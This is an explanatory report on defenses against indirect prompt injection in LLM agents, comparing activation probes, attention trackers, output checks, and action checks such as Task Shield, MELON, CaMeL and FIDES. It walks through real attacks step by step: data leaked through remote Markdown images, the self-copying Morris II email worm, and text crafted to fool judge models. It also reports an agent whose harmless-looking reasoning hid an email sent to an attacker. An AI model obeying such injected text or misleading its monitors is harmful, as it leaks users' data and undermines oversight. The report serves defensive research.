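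The exposure probe also fits the explanation poorly. Like PIShield, it was trained on labels for whether an injection was present and uses the last activation before the reply, yet it did better on successful attacks. The choice of training examples may matter as much as the labels.

Another study that Gupta and Tembey cite, on a system called BASIS, trained one probe to detect whether an attack was present and another to predict whether it would succeed in making the model obey. The first probe separated attacks from clean contexts perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but scored only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed. The second averaged 0.953 on that task.

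The right response to an alarm therefore depends on the detector. If PIShield flags the supplier's email, the email probably contains injected text, which is a reason to quarantine it, but the model may have ignored that text. The absence of a PIShield alarm is weak evidence that the assistant is safe, because PIShield is worse at detecting the attacks that work. A high score from Attention Tracker is a reason to stop the agent before its next tool call, but a low score doesn't rule out that the email contains an injection that could hijack another model.

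Gupta and Tembey had to adapt the methods to a common test, so their results do not rank the original versions. They gave PIShield the task and the outside content together, for example, instead of the content alone. They trained the exposure probe on agent runs but tested it on single prompts. J-lens, an Anthropic research tool for translating activations into words, was not designed as a detector. Their version of J-lens also used the first 20 tokens of the response, so it could not stop the model from starting to reply.

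The published examples of harmless controls, such as a request to a web server and an extract from Jordanian labor law, contain no instruction addressed to the model. The paper does not report how Attention Tracker behaves when an agent properly follows a helpful instruction from a web page, though doing so should also draw the model's attention to outside content. The researchers also did not set thresholds, so the results provide no false positive rate that could be applied to a company's mail, where attacks are rare.

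### Recognizing an attack and carrying it out

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced the exposure probe in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They studied multi-step agents on the AgentDojo benchmark and labeled each step by whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the agent did next.

The researchers trained probes on eight combinations of environment, attack and system instructions, then tested the probes on 16 combinations in which all three were new. Across eight open-weight models with two billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same test data to choose the best layer for each model.

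On Qwen3-8B, the exposure probe scored between 0.959 and 0.976 on four overlapping test sets. Probes trained to predict whether the attack would succeed scored lower, from 0.825 to 0.891. Predicting success is harder because an agent that has just read an injection may take several more steps before the outcome is settled.

The probe's score also depends on when the activations are read. On Qwen3-8B, the best score on new combinations was at least 0.976 at three of the four positions around the start of the model's turn, 0.935 after the model had written its reasoning, and 0.794 after it had written the tool call. An operator using such a probe should therefore read the activations before the agent acts.

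Dong and colleagues then examined what Qwen3-8B did after encountering an injection. They took 634 steps, from two of the hardest combinations, in which an injection was present and the probe had flagged it. GPT-5.4 read the model's written reasoning and its next action, and sorted the steps into three groups:

| What GPT-5.4 found | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning recognized the risk, but the model took no effective defensive action | 298 | 47.0% |
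| The reasoning did not consider the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| The reasoning rejected the injection, and the action did not advance it | 140 | 22.1% |

In 47.0% of the steps, the model wrote that something was wrong and then failed to defend itself. A detector that checked only whether the model noticed a problem could count these steps as safe. This figure is not an attack success rate, because GPT-5.4 judged each step separately and an action could advance the attacker's goal without completing it. The figures also come from a small model in conditions where attacks often succeeded.

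The researchers next used the probe to warn the model. When the probe's score passed 0.5, their software inserted a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning, with a reminder to return to the user's task. On the eight hardest combinations, this reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. The model completed 69.1% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than without the defense. It completed only 54.3% when the software inserted the warning at every step, regardless of the probe's score.

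Adding a safety reminder to every tool result requires no probe and sometimes worked nearly as well. On the larger Qwen3.5-27B, the probe and warning reduced the attack success rate from 34.6% to zero. The reminder reduced it to 0.1%, and the model completed almost as many ordinary tasks. The probe's advantage was clearest on the weaker Qwen3-8B, where the reminder left a success rate of 18.2%.

### What else the probe might have learned

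If every injected email in a training set is longer than every clean one, a probe could score perfectly by estimating length, but fail on a short injection. It could also learn where the injected text usually appears or which dataset an example comes from. AUROC on similar test data would not reveal these shortcuts.

Gupta and Tembey cite two studies that found such shortcuts. Yanhang Li, Zhichao Fan and Zexin Zhuang found that length, position or the look of the screen could explain an injection probe's high score. Max Fomin found that probes used clues about which dataset an example came from, and that they became much less accurate on a dataset left out of training.

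Kawasaki and Lee (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, which the security company HiddenLayer sponsored. They trained probes on activations from five small models and tested each probe on four datasets. The average AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.99 on new examples from the dataset used in training, but only 0.58 on the other datasets.

Attention Tracker had a similar problem, averaging 0.97 on short single prompts but 0.57, close to chance, on AgentDojo. AgentDojo's tool results are long, and in Llama 3 8B the focus scores of attacks and harmless inputs largely overlapped. Hung and colleagues had found that length had little effect, but they tested that on short prompts.

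Kawasaki and Lee also found that about 42% of the heads in Qwen2 1.5B paid more attention to the user's request when an AgentDojo attack was present. Attention Tracker, which assumes the opposite, discards such heads. A classifier that can use them reached an average AUROC of 0.94 across the five models when trained on AgentDojo examples, but no more than 0.65 when trained on other data.

The AgentDojo test used only 51 examples, so these figures are imprecise. It also did not separate attacks the model obeyed from those it ignored. That may explain part of the gap between 0.57 and the 0.949 that Gupta and Tembey found for successful attacks on a newer model with a simpler prompt layout.

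Dong and colleagues tested for shortcuts by training probes on different amounts of data. Probes trained on few examples did much better on their training data than on new combinations, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts. The gap narrowed as the training set grew. The Qwen3-8B probe trained on the most data scored 0.965 on about 15,000 steps from two other agent benchmarks. Kawasaki and Lee had far fewer AgentDojo examples to train on, which is a likely reason their probes transferred so poorly.

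More data did not solve the problem in every setting. In Gupta and Tembey's test, an exposure probe trained on AgentDojo scored 0.836 on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma over all attacks. The change from agent runs to single prompts may explain the drop, but an operator's own system will also differ from AgentDojo. A better test would use pairs of real emails that have the same length and differ only in the injected text. Kawasaki and Lee built 272 such pairs by having a language model remove the injections from attack emails, but they did not match the lengths. Attention Tracker averaged 0.89 on these pairs.

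An attacker who knows about the probe might also try to evade it. Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite injected text until it hijacked the agent, and the probes still scored at least 0.99 on these attacks. But the rewriting aimed only to hijack the agent, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who optimizes the text against the probe.

### Who can look inside

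All these methods need access to the model's internals, which a company has if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers. A company that pays to use a closed model usually receives only text, so it depends on the developer to run the detector. Hung and colleagues suggest that developers could share summary figures, such as the focus score, without exposing the rest of the internals.

Reading attention can also take a lot of memory. The fast software that normally runs these models does not keep the full table of attention weights. Kawasaki and Lee found that keeping it increased peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens, only a few pages of text. A probe on activations needed only 2.2 gigabytes. The attention table grows with the square of the input's length, but Attention Tracker needs just the row for the last token, so better software could reduce the memory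 required.

For closed models, Dong and colleagues suggest giving a copy of the agent's context to a small open model and reading the small model's activations. When they tried this with records from other open models, the probe on Qwen3-8B detected injections about as well as each model's own probe. This method can show that injected text is present, but it is weaker evidence that the assistant is obeying it, because Qwen3-8B might follow an instruction that the larger model ignores, or ignore one that the larger model follows.

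### Reading the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool, and software can search this text for signs of an attack without access to activations. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability, which is how well a model can be overseen by methods like this, had decreased in GPT-6 Astra.

In Dong and colleagues' study, when GPT-5.4 found both defensive reasoning and a safe action, the attack eventually failed in 92.9% of cases. But GPT-5.4 found both in fewer than half of the cases where the attack failed, so their absence is weak evidence that an attack will succeed.

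Reasoning can also look harmless right before a harmful action. In one run, a user asked for the best-rated French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sunday. The defense inserted its warning about outside instructions. The model then compared opening hours and ratings, chose a restaurant, and wrote that it would provide the details. Instead, it used the mail tool to send an email to the attacker's chosen address, which its reasoning had never mentioned.

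## Can the draft itself be checked before it is shown or sent?

A company can check what a model writes even if it cannot read the model's activations. Software can hold back a summary, a reply or a piece of code until it passes an output check. For a false summary or a wrong account number, this is the last chance to catch the error with software before someone relies on the text.

A manipulated draft may not look unusual. A reply to a supplier that contains the wrong bank details may have no instruction, forbidden word or odd phrase in it. The same reply would be correct if the supplier had really given that account number. Whether the reply is malicious depends on the source and on what the user wanted, which are not in the draft.

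Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, found that a draft can show little sign of an injection. They gave Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, 50 hospital discharge letters with injected text that made it leave out diseases and reassure the reader. A second language model checked the answers alone for signs of manipulation and flagged two of the 50. It flagged one when the researchers delivered the injection in a different form. Two physicians who reviewed a sample of the answers also flagged almost none with this kind of manipulation.

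The second model flagged more answers (12 of 50) when the injected text promoted a particular blood pressure drug, but mostly because the answers revealed the attack. Of those 12, 11 cited an "institutional prescribing note" as the reason for the choice. In another version of the attack, all 50 answers recommended the drug without mentioning any such note, and the model flagged none. When the drug attack came in an image, physicians flagged 87% and 74% of the answers in its two versions, while the model flagged 53% and 21%.

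The researchers also had software translate Gemma's activations into plain language. Using these descriptions, the second model flagged 49 and 45 of the 50 answers that left out diseases, so Gemma's activations contained evidence of the attack that the answers did not. It flagged only seven of the 50 answers in the drug attack that left no trace in the text.

Most of the proposed checks therefore compare the draft with something else. The table applies them to the false summary in Gibney's test, where hidden text changed the amount and date of an invoice. Gibney did not test any output checks, so the third column gives predictions.

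| Check | What it must be given | Would it flag the false summary? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The draft and a list of forbidden items, such as remote images | No, because the false amount and date are ordinary text | Some useful links and images disappear |
| Similarity | The draft and everything the model read | Probably not, because honest summaries also reuse words from the source | False alarms on quotations |
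| Grounding | The draft and the text a person can see | Yes | A reliable copy of the visible text |
| Regeneration | The draft and a cleaned copy of the source | Yes, if the cleaning removes the false figures | At least one more model run |
| Second model, draft only | The draft and written criteria | Probably not | One more model call |
| Second model with the source | The draft, the request and the source | Probably, because the hidden text contained instructions | A slower call to a model that the source could influence |

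### Links and remote images

Displaying an answer can leak data before anyone reads it. Chat programs often format answers in Markdown, a simple notation in which an image is just a web address for the browser to fetch. The leak has four steps:

1. Injected text makes the model add an image from the attacker's server to its answer.
2. The model puts private data into the image's address.
3. The program displays the answer, and the browser requests the address in order to show the image.
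4. The attacker's server records the request, including the data.

The user doesn't have to click on anything, and the image itself can be invisible.

The security company PromptArmor demonstrated this on Writer.com, a writing assistant for businesses. In its *Data Exfiltration from Writer.com via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2023), a user uploads a file of client data and asks for a report that also draws on a web page containing injected text in white type. When the assistant displays the report, the contents of the file, including invented social security numbers and salaries, reach the researchers' server.

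PromptArmor told Writer about the flaw on 29 November 2023. Writer replied on 5 December that it did not consider it a security issue, because real customer accounts could not access websites. PromptArmor answered that paid accounts had the same flaw and published its findings on 15 December. By 19 December, Writer.com no longer displayed Markdown images or clickable links.

Writer.com already limited the domains from which a browser could load images on its pages. But the list of allowed domains included all of CloudFront, an Amazon service that anyone can use to host files, and the researchers had put their server there (Willison, 2023, *Data exfiltration from Writer.com with indirect prompt injection*).

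The same kind of mistake was still occurring in 2026. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an email assistant that leaked sensitive messages to an attacker's Google Form when the user asked for a summary of recent mail. The assistant allowed images from docs.google.com, and according to Willison (2026), Google Forms on that domain saves data that arrives in a web request. Superhuman quickly fixed the flaw. A list of allowed domains is therefore safe only if attackers cannot collect data at any address on those domains.

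The check also has to finish before any software contacts the address. hapticpaper's *Notion AI* (2026), a short summary of another PromptArmor report, describes a product that asked users whether they trusted an outside address. The browser requested the image before the user could answer, so refusing did not prevent the leak.

A draft with its images removed can still leak data if the messaging app previews links, because the app fetches the linked page and thereby sends any data in the address to the attacker. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* reports that tests found this problem in Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio and in Slack with certain bots.

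### Text copied from a source

Some injections have to appear in the draft because that is how they spread. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes an example called Morris II. An email contains injected text that makes an assistant copy the text into its replies, along with private information from other emails. The recipient's assistant stores the reply and can copy the text again if it later retrieves the reply as background for another email. The researchers tested this only on their own application, using public collections of real emails.

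They also proposed a guardrail, the Virtual Donkey, that looks for this copying. It compares the draft with each email the model read, using three standard measures of overlap. BLEU counts matching runs of words, ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, and METEOR also accepts near matches. The software keeps the highest score on each measure and combines them as

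z = b + w₁ · BLEU + w₂ · ROUGE-L + w₃ · METEOR,

where training sets the constant b and the three weights. It then converts z into a probability in the same way as a linear probe. If the probability is above a threshold, the user gets a warning and decides whether to send the draft.

Cohen and colleagues made 10,000 drafts, half of them with the worm, then trained the guardrail on 70% of them and tested it on the rest. When they set the threshold to catch every worm, the guardrail also flagged 1.5% of the harmless drafts. The main test used only one version of the injected text. With 20 other jailbreaks in its place, the AUROC was between 0.96 and 1.0, depending on the measures used. It fell to between 0.79 and 0.97 on emails from a different collection. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the guardrail.

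*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested a later public version of the guardrail against text that spreads in altered wording. The injected text asked an email assistant to add seven to a ticket number and pass the instruction on. The assistant's reply went to a second assistant, whose reply went to a third, each time with a new ticket number. Xiao counted the first reply as a working copy of the instruction, even if the wording had changed, when both later assistants correctly added seven to their new ticket numbers.

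With GPT-6-luna as the assistant, 19 of 72 attacks produced a working copy. The guardrail caught 11 and missed eight. It also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies:

| What the user asked for | Legitimate replies flagged |
|---|---|
| An ordinary acknowledgment | 0 of 48 |
| A paraphrase of an earlier email | 2 of 48 |
| A word-for-word quotation | 37 of 48 |
| Reuse of a full template | 31 of 48 |

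The check flagged every reply that correctly reproduced the requested quotation or template. Half of the legitimate tasks required copying, so the overall false-alarm rate of 36% does not apply to ordinary email. For routine replies, a company would see a rate closer to the zero in the first row.

A stricter threshold did not help. Xiao chose one at which the guardrail flagged none of a separate set of 192 legitimate replies, but it still flagged 15 of the new legitimate replies and caught only one of the 19 working copies. With GPT-6.1-sol, none of the 72 attacks worked, yet the guardrail flagged 98 of 192 legitimate replies at the original threshold.

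The public version of the guardrail has an AUROC of 0.998 on its own test data, but that data counts a draft as infected if it contains a fixed phrase from the original worm. Across two experiments, Xiao compared replies that spread the instruction with legitimate ones and got an AUROC of 0.527, barely above chance. The experiments used only one harmless procedure, so they show that the guardrail can fail, but not how often it would fail against real worms.

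Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker could also write the copied text in invisible characters. A person reviewing the draft would then miss the text, but a fixed rule could delete such characters before the email goes out. The rule would need exceptions, because some languages and emoji use invisible characters to join or separate visible ones.

### Tracing names, dates and amounts

A grounding check looks for each factual detail of the draft in the source. For an invoice summary, it could work like this:

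1. The software lists the names, dates and amounts in the summary.
2. It converts them to a standard form, so that "3 Sept" matches "3 September".
3. It searches for each one in the text that a person would see.
4. It flags any detail that is missing.

The check would flag the amount of EUR 46,200 and the date of 3 September in Gibney's false summary, because neither was in the visible email. If it searched everything the model received, it would find both in the hidden text and pass the summary. A tool like Murray's, which compares a file with an image of the page, could supply the visible text.

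Gibney recommends giving the model only the visible text and also comparing its output with the source. The comparison would help against hidden text only if the software that prepares the email fails to remove some of it and if the check extracts the visible text in a different way. It could also catch figures that the model made up without any attack.

Comparing the two copies can reveal an attack. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs a project on generative AI security at the nonprofit OWASP, told ReversingLabs that detecting text hidden from the reader is much easier than detecting prompt injections in general.

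A grounding check cannot detect a false statement that is visible in the source. It can also miss a real detail in the wrong place, such as the total of one invoice next to the number of another. Drafts unaffected by an injection often contain figures that appear in no source. If a customer asks what she spent in March, the answer is a sum, and the software would have to recalculate it to tell whether it was wrong.

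Finding omissions requires checking whether details in the source appear in the draft. Gibney's false summaries, for example, did not mention the real deadline. But every summary leaves something out, so someone has to decide which details are essential, such as the due date of an invoice or the diagnoses in a discharge letter. Hauke and colleagues' reassuring answers might pass a search for unsupported details because they contained so few. Checking them against a list of required diagnoses would reveal what was missing.

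Gibney did not test the comparison he recommends. None of the studies described here measured how many injections a grounding check would catch or how many drafts unaffected by injection it would wrongly flag.

### Writing the draft again

A regeneration check has the model do the task again with different material and compares the results. If the two drafts give different amounts, the software can hold both for review.

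The second run could use a cleaned copy of the source, which the cleaning step in *CausalArmor* (2026) might supply. In that step, a language model receives the user's request and the outside text, removes instructions and hidden text, and returns only the facts relevant to the request. The false amount in Gibney's email looks like a relevant fact, so the cleaning model might keep it if it could not detect that the amount was hidden. Both drafts would then contain the same error. A second run based only on the visible text would avoid this.

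Another option is to regenerate the draft with one source left out at a time. For a report based on ten documents, this takes ten more runs. If a claim disappears when one web page is missing, the claim probably depends on that page alone. Many legitimate claims also depend on a single source, so a reviewer can use the result to decide where to look, but not to conclude that anything is wrong. The method is useless for a summary of one email, since nothing would be left to summarize.

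The comparison has to ignore differences in wording, because a model can summarize the same clean email in many ways. Important details, such as a deadline, may vary less between summaries.

*SecInfer* (2025) uses a related method, in which the model writes several candidate responses under different system prompts. But every candidate is based on the same contaminated text. If the injection hijacks all of them, they may all give the same false amount, so their agreement would not show that the amount is right. No study described here measured how well comparing regenerated drafts catches false summaries.

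### A second model as judge

A company can also have a second model judge the draft. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a setup in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, receives the main model's response and written safety criteria, then labels the response safe or harmful. Criteria for harmful content would not help with the invoice, because a wrong amount is not harmful content.

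A judge that also receives the request and the source has more evidence to use. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reduces the amount of source text the judge has to read. It runs an open model over the request, the sources and the finished output, and measures the attention from the output's tokens to each part of the sources. It keeps the three passages that receive the most attention, each about 210 tokens long. The judge, a small language model, compares these passages with the request and the output, using written rules about what counts as an injection, and gives a reason for its verdict.

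The researchers tested this on long documents with two kinds of attack, and the table gives the success rate for each:

| Task | No defense | With AgentWatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing government reports | 86% and 89% | 6% and 0% |
| Summarizing news articles | 81% and 87% | 5% and 0% |
| Completing code | 32% and 50% | 3% and 2% |

When there was no attack, AgentWatcher did not change the quality of the output on any of the three tasks. In a separate test on agents, each check took 8.2 seconds on average, and the researchers recommend running it only before risky actions. A user might accept an eight-second delay before an email is sent, but probably not before every summary.

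An attack counted as a success if the model completed the task in the injected text, so the results don't show whether AgentWatcher would detect a false figure. Gibney's hidden text contained instructions, which the judge could recognize. If the email had only stated a false amount, the judge would have had less evidence.

Wang and colleagues also explain why checking an email's recipient cannot replace checking its text. An attacker could leave the recipient unchanged and have the assistant add a phishing message to the body. A rule about who may receive the email would not block that message.

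### Generated code

Software can analyze code more thoroughly than prose, and can also run the code. A review compares the new lines with what the developer asked for. If the task was to correct a spelling mistake, a new outside package needs an explanation. Static analysis examines the code without running it and looks for known dangerous patterns, such as code that lets a stranger's text reach a database as a command.

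Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published in May 2025, shows what these checks would have to catch. GitLab Duo is an assistant on GitLab, a site where programmers store and review code. The security company's researchers hid instructions in places that Duo reads, including source code, comments and the descriptions of merge requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. The hidden instructions made Duo include a malicious package in the code it suggested. In another test, hidden instructions made Duo tell reviewers that a malicious merge request was safe.

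Static analysis might not flag the suggested code, because a line that loads a malicious package can look like any other. The tool would have to check the package's name against a list of approved packages or examine the package itself. Static analysis also cannot detect that a feature is missing unless someone has written down the requirement. False alarms limit its use in practice, because developers abandon analysis tools that raise too many, according to research cited in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026).

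The same attack also leaked private code through an image. Duo displayed its answers line by line as the model wrote them, so the browser could act on part of an answer before the rest had arrived. Legit Security reported the flaws in February 2025, and GitLab changed Duo to stop it displaying images or forms that point to outside domains. Legit Security says GitLab confirmed fixing both the leak and the prompt injection, but describes only this display change, which alone would not stop Duo from suggesting a malicious package.

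### What should a checker read?

Duo was acting as a checker when it described a malicious merge request to reviewers as safe, and the attacker had written part of the text it was checking. A checker that reads the source can be influenced by it, but it needs the source to detect omissions. The second model in Hauke and colleagues' study did not read the source, so it could not detect that a diagnosis was missing.

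*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes JudgeDeceiver, an automated attack on judge models. It searches for text that reads naturally enough to avoid detection and makes a judge prefer the attacker's answer, wherever that answer appears in a list. Such text does not have to contain a command. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested attacks that change a judge's verdict only through the content it evaluates. Filters that look for the wording of commands are not designed to catch these attacks. The study proposes checking whether several judges agree.

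A checker that never sees the source can still read the attacker's words, because the draft can contain them. In the Morris II attack, the draft includes the whole injection.

Replacing the judge model with ordinary software does not solve the problem either. Fujiyama and Shamim studied 15 automatic checks that decide whether an attack on a website has worked. They could fool nine, all of which based their decision on material the attacker could write. Simple rules were easier to fool than language models. When the deciding evidence came from a channel the attacker could not write to, the attacks' success rate fell from 97% to zero. In the invoice example, the company's purchase order could provide such evidence, because hidden text in an email cannot change it.

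Structured extraction limits what can pass from the source to the checker. In CaMeL, a system that Xiao describes, a model without tools reads the outside text and fills in predefined fields. An invoice might have fields for the supplier, the amount and the due date. If the amount field accepts only a number, it cannot carry an instruction to the checker, though a free-text field such as "notes" could. The amount field can still carry a false amount, such as EUR 46,200, because it accepts any number, so the extraction has to start from the visible text.

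A general summary does not fit into a few fields. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) notes that an assistant needs the whole email to summarize it, so extraction might leave the injection in. To solve this, the paper proposes giving the email to a model and checking whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does not, the software treats the email as safe. Gibney's email would probably pass this check, since its hidden text asked only for a different summary.

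Even a checker that has the source and cannot be influenced may lack information about what is allowed. Xiao made 64 pairs of cases in which the request, the source and the reply were identical, but an outside rule permitted the reply in one case and forbade it in the other. A checker without the rule must treat both cases alike. If it approves with probability p, its expected accuracy on a pair is

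½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. With the rule, it can get all 128 cases right. In the supplier example, a reply with a new account number could be the result of an attack, or the employee might have agreed to the change by phone. Software cannot tell these apart from the emails and the draft alone.

For invoices, ordinary software could combine these ideas without giving a model the final decision. It could compare the amount and due date in the visible email with those in the draft and the purchase order, then show the employee any mismatch and the source of each figure. No study described here has tested this combination, and it would work only where the company has its own record of the facts. It also wouldn't reveal the theft of the invoice in the supplier example.

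## Can the actions behind an answer be checked against the request?

A payment or a password change leaves a record that does not depend on what the model writes afterward. The model proposes each tool call, but ordinary software carries it out and can log it. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, a log would have shown the injected action even when the answer concealed it.

The log entry for an action, such as a password change, looks the same whether the user or an attacker asked for it. An action check therefore compares each proposed call with the user's request, or with the source the call may have come from, before the software carries it out.

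Suppose a bank customer asks an agent what she spent in March. The agent fetches her transactions, one of which contains injected text, and then proposes a call that would change her password.

### Does the call help the user?

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, propose checking whether every call contributes to something the user asked for. Their system, Task Shield, works in four steps:

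1. A language model lists the tasks in the user's messages. Here the only task is to find the March total.
2. The model extracts instructions from everything that follows, including tool results, the agent's own text and its proposed calls.
3. It scores each instruction from 0 to 1 for its contribution to each of the user's tasks, and the software adds up the scores.
4. If a call's total is zero, the software blocks the call, explains the problem to the agent and repeats the user's tasks. The agent can then try something else.

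Fetching the transactions should score high because the March total depends on them. A call can also score well without completing a task itself, such as checking which meeting rooms are free before booking one. The password change contributes nothing to the March total, so it should score zero. Task Shield might flag the instruction to change the password earlier, when the transaction arrives.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield reduced the success rate of the strongest attack tested from 47.69% to 2.07%. It also raised the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack from 50.08% to 69.79%. The attack still succeeded in 6.25% of banking cases, compared with less than 1.5% in each of the other three environments. Malicious payments may be harder to recognize in banking because payments are normal there.

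Lee and colleagues used Task Shield as the action check in their tests, and the attacks that got past it often left no sign in the answer. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, the same kind of attack succeeded 12.33% of the time despite Task Shield. An attack that Lee and colleagues designed succeeded 47.84% of the time on that model without a defense and 20.23% of the time with Task Shield.

The judging model reads the tool results, so injected text could influence its scores too. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the system might defeat it, and that a weaker model might judge less well. They give no figure for the added cost, but say the price of model queries limited them to one benchmark and one family of models.

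### Would the source alone produce the same call?

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, avoid having to judge whether a call is useful. If injected text is in control, they reason, the agent should propose much the same call even when it does not know the user's request. Their method runs the model a second time to find out:

1. Before the agent's next call runs, the software copies all the tool results so far into a separate prompt.
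2. That prompt replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarizing the content and carrying out any instructions in it.
3. The software stores any tool calls the model proposes in this masked run, without executing them.
4. It compares the agent's real call with the stored ones and stops the agent if any of them is similar enough.

In the masked run, the model gets the same transactions but not the customer's request about March spending. If it also proposes changing the password, the idea probably came from the transactions, not the customer.

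To compare two calls, the software describes each in words and converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a and b are the two lists, then

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|),

and a value above 0.8 triggers the alarm. For an email, the comparison covers the recipient but not the message. The software keeps calls from earlier masked runs because the agent may do some of the user's work before it turns to the injected task.

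MELON is meant to catch injections that the agent obeys, so it does not raise an alarm when a suspicious call appears only in the masked run. In that case, the real agent may have ignored the injection.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%, and that of the strongest attack from 51.03% to 0.95%. But MELON ends the whole run when it raises an alarm, which would protect the bank customer's password but leave her without her March total. Ending runs this way reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under the strongest attack from 54.05% to 32.91%.

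The second run roughly doubles the cost of using the model, although both runs can happen at the same time. MELON also stopped nine of 97 tasks that contained no attack. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these as real security risks, but a user who wrote the list would probably see a false alarm.

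The paper's title calls the defense "provable", which refers to a larger version that averages the results of n masked runs, each with a different neutral task. If θ is the alarm threshold and μ the average similarity when there is no attack, then

probability of a false alarm ≤ e^(−2n(θ − μ)²).

For 100 runs, a threshold of 0.5 and an average of 0.3, the formula gives a bound of about 0.03%, slightly more than the 0.018% in the paper. The bound holds only if the runs make errors independently, which is doubtful when they use the same model and read the same source. A hundred extra runs at every step would also take a lot of compute, and the main tests used only one.

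### A judge that does not read the page

Task Shield and MELON both give the attacker's text to the model that helps decide. Google tries to avoid this in Chrome, whose built-in agent can click and type on websites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model called the User Alignment Critic:

1. The planning model reads the page and proposes an action.
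2. The software gives the critic metadata about that action, but no unfiltered page content.
3. The critic compares the action with the user's goal and approves or vetoes it.
4. After a veto, the planning model receives feedback and can make a new plan. If it keeps failing, it can return control to the user.

For the bank customer, the critic would receive a question about spending and a proposed password change, which should be enough for a veto. The injected text could not reach the critic directly. But the planning model has read that text and chooses the action, so an attacker might still influence some of what the critic receives. How much depends on which details count as metadata. Parker does not specify, for example, whether they include the words the agent would type into a form.

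Chrome also limits which sites the agent may use for a task. A separate component selects the relevant sites without reading untrusted web content, so a hijacked agent should be unable to carry private data from the bank's site to an unrelated one. The first version of this limit was simpler than the full design, in which the agent may read some sites but act only on others.

Google Cloud describes the critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature. Parker's December 2025 post contains no attack success rates or false positive rates, so readers cannot compare the critic's accuracy with that of Task Shield or MELON.

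### Following data from its source

Provenance tracking relies on fixed rules about where data came from. The best-known example is CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that partly inspired the Chrome critic. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
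2. Ordinary software runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When a step depends on the meaning of outside text, a "quarantined" model without tools extracts the necessary value.
4. The software labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each call, a policy examines the labels and allows or denies the call.

The privileged model would plan to fetch the customer's transactions, add up the March amounts and report the total. It finishes this plan before any model reads the transactions, so the injected text cannot add a password change. The injected text could still corrupt a value that the quarantined model extracts, such as the account number for a bill payment. A policy can use the labels to block a payment if the account number came from a stranger's email.

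*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares rules about where data came from with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do on a computer. A sandbox that permits email cannot stop an agent from emailing private data to an attacker, but a rule about the data's origin can. The paper also notes that features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where data will flow.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the agent plan as it goes. FIDES labels each piece of data trusted or untrusted, and anything that draws on both counts as untrusted. It also tracks who may read each piece. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a text based on both.

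When a tool returns untrusted text, the agent sees only the name of a variable that holds it. The agent can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. If the agent opens the variable itself, its context becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential tool calls from then on. The bank customer's agent would therefore either never see the injected text or, after seeing it, be unable to change her password.

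With GPT-4o as the agent, 152 AgentDojo attacks succeeded without protection. With FIDES and its policies, AgentDojo's software counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was real. When they switched the policies off and only hid the untrusted text in variables, 21 attacks succeeded, because the agent could still open the variables.

This protection made the agents much less useful on some kinds of work. The table shows the share of tasks they completed without an attack. o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, was stronger than GPT-4o, though both are now old.

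| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no protection | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| o1, no protection | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| o1, FIDES with policies | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

The stronger model recovered much of the loss on the travel tasks, where GPT-4o had often misused the variables. It helped little on the banking tasks, because many of them require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids whichever model is used.

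The perfect security result also depends on how the researchers chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered exactly the fields where the attacks would appear. A bank would have to label its data without knowing which fields attackers would use.

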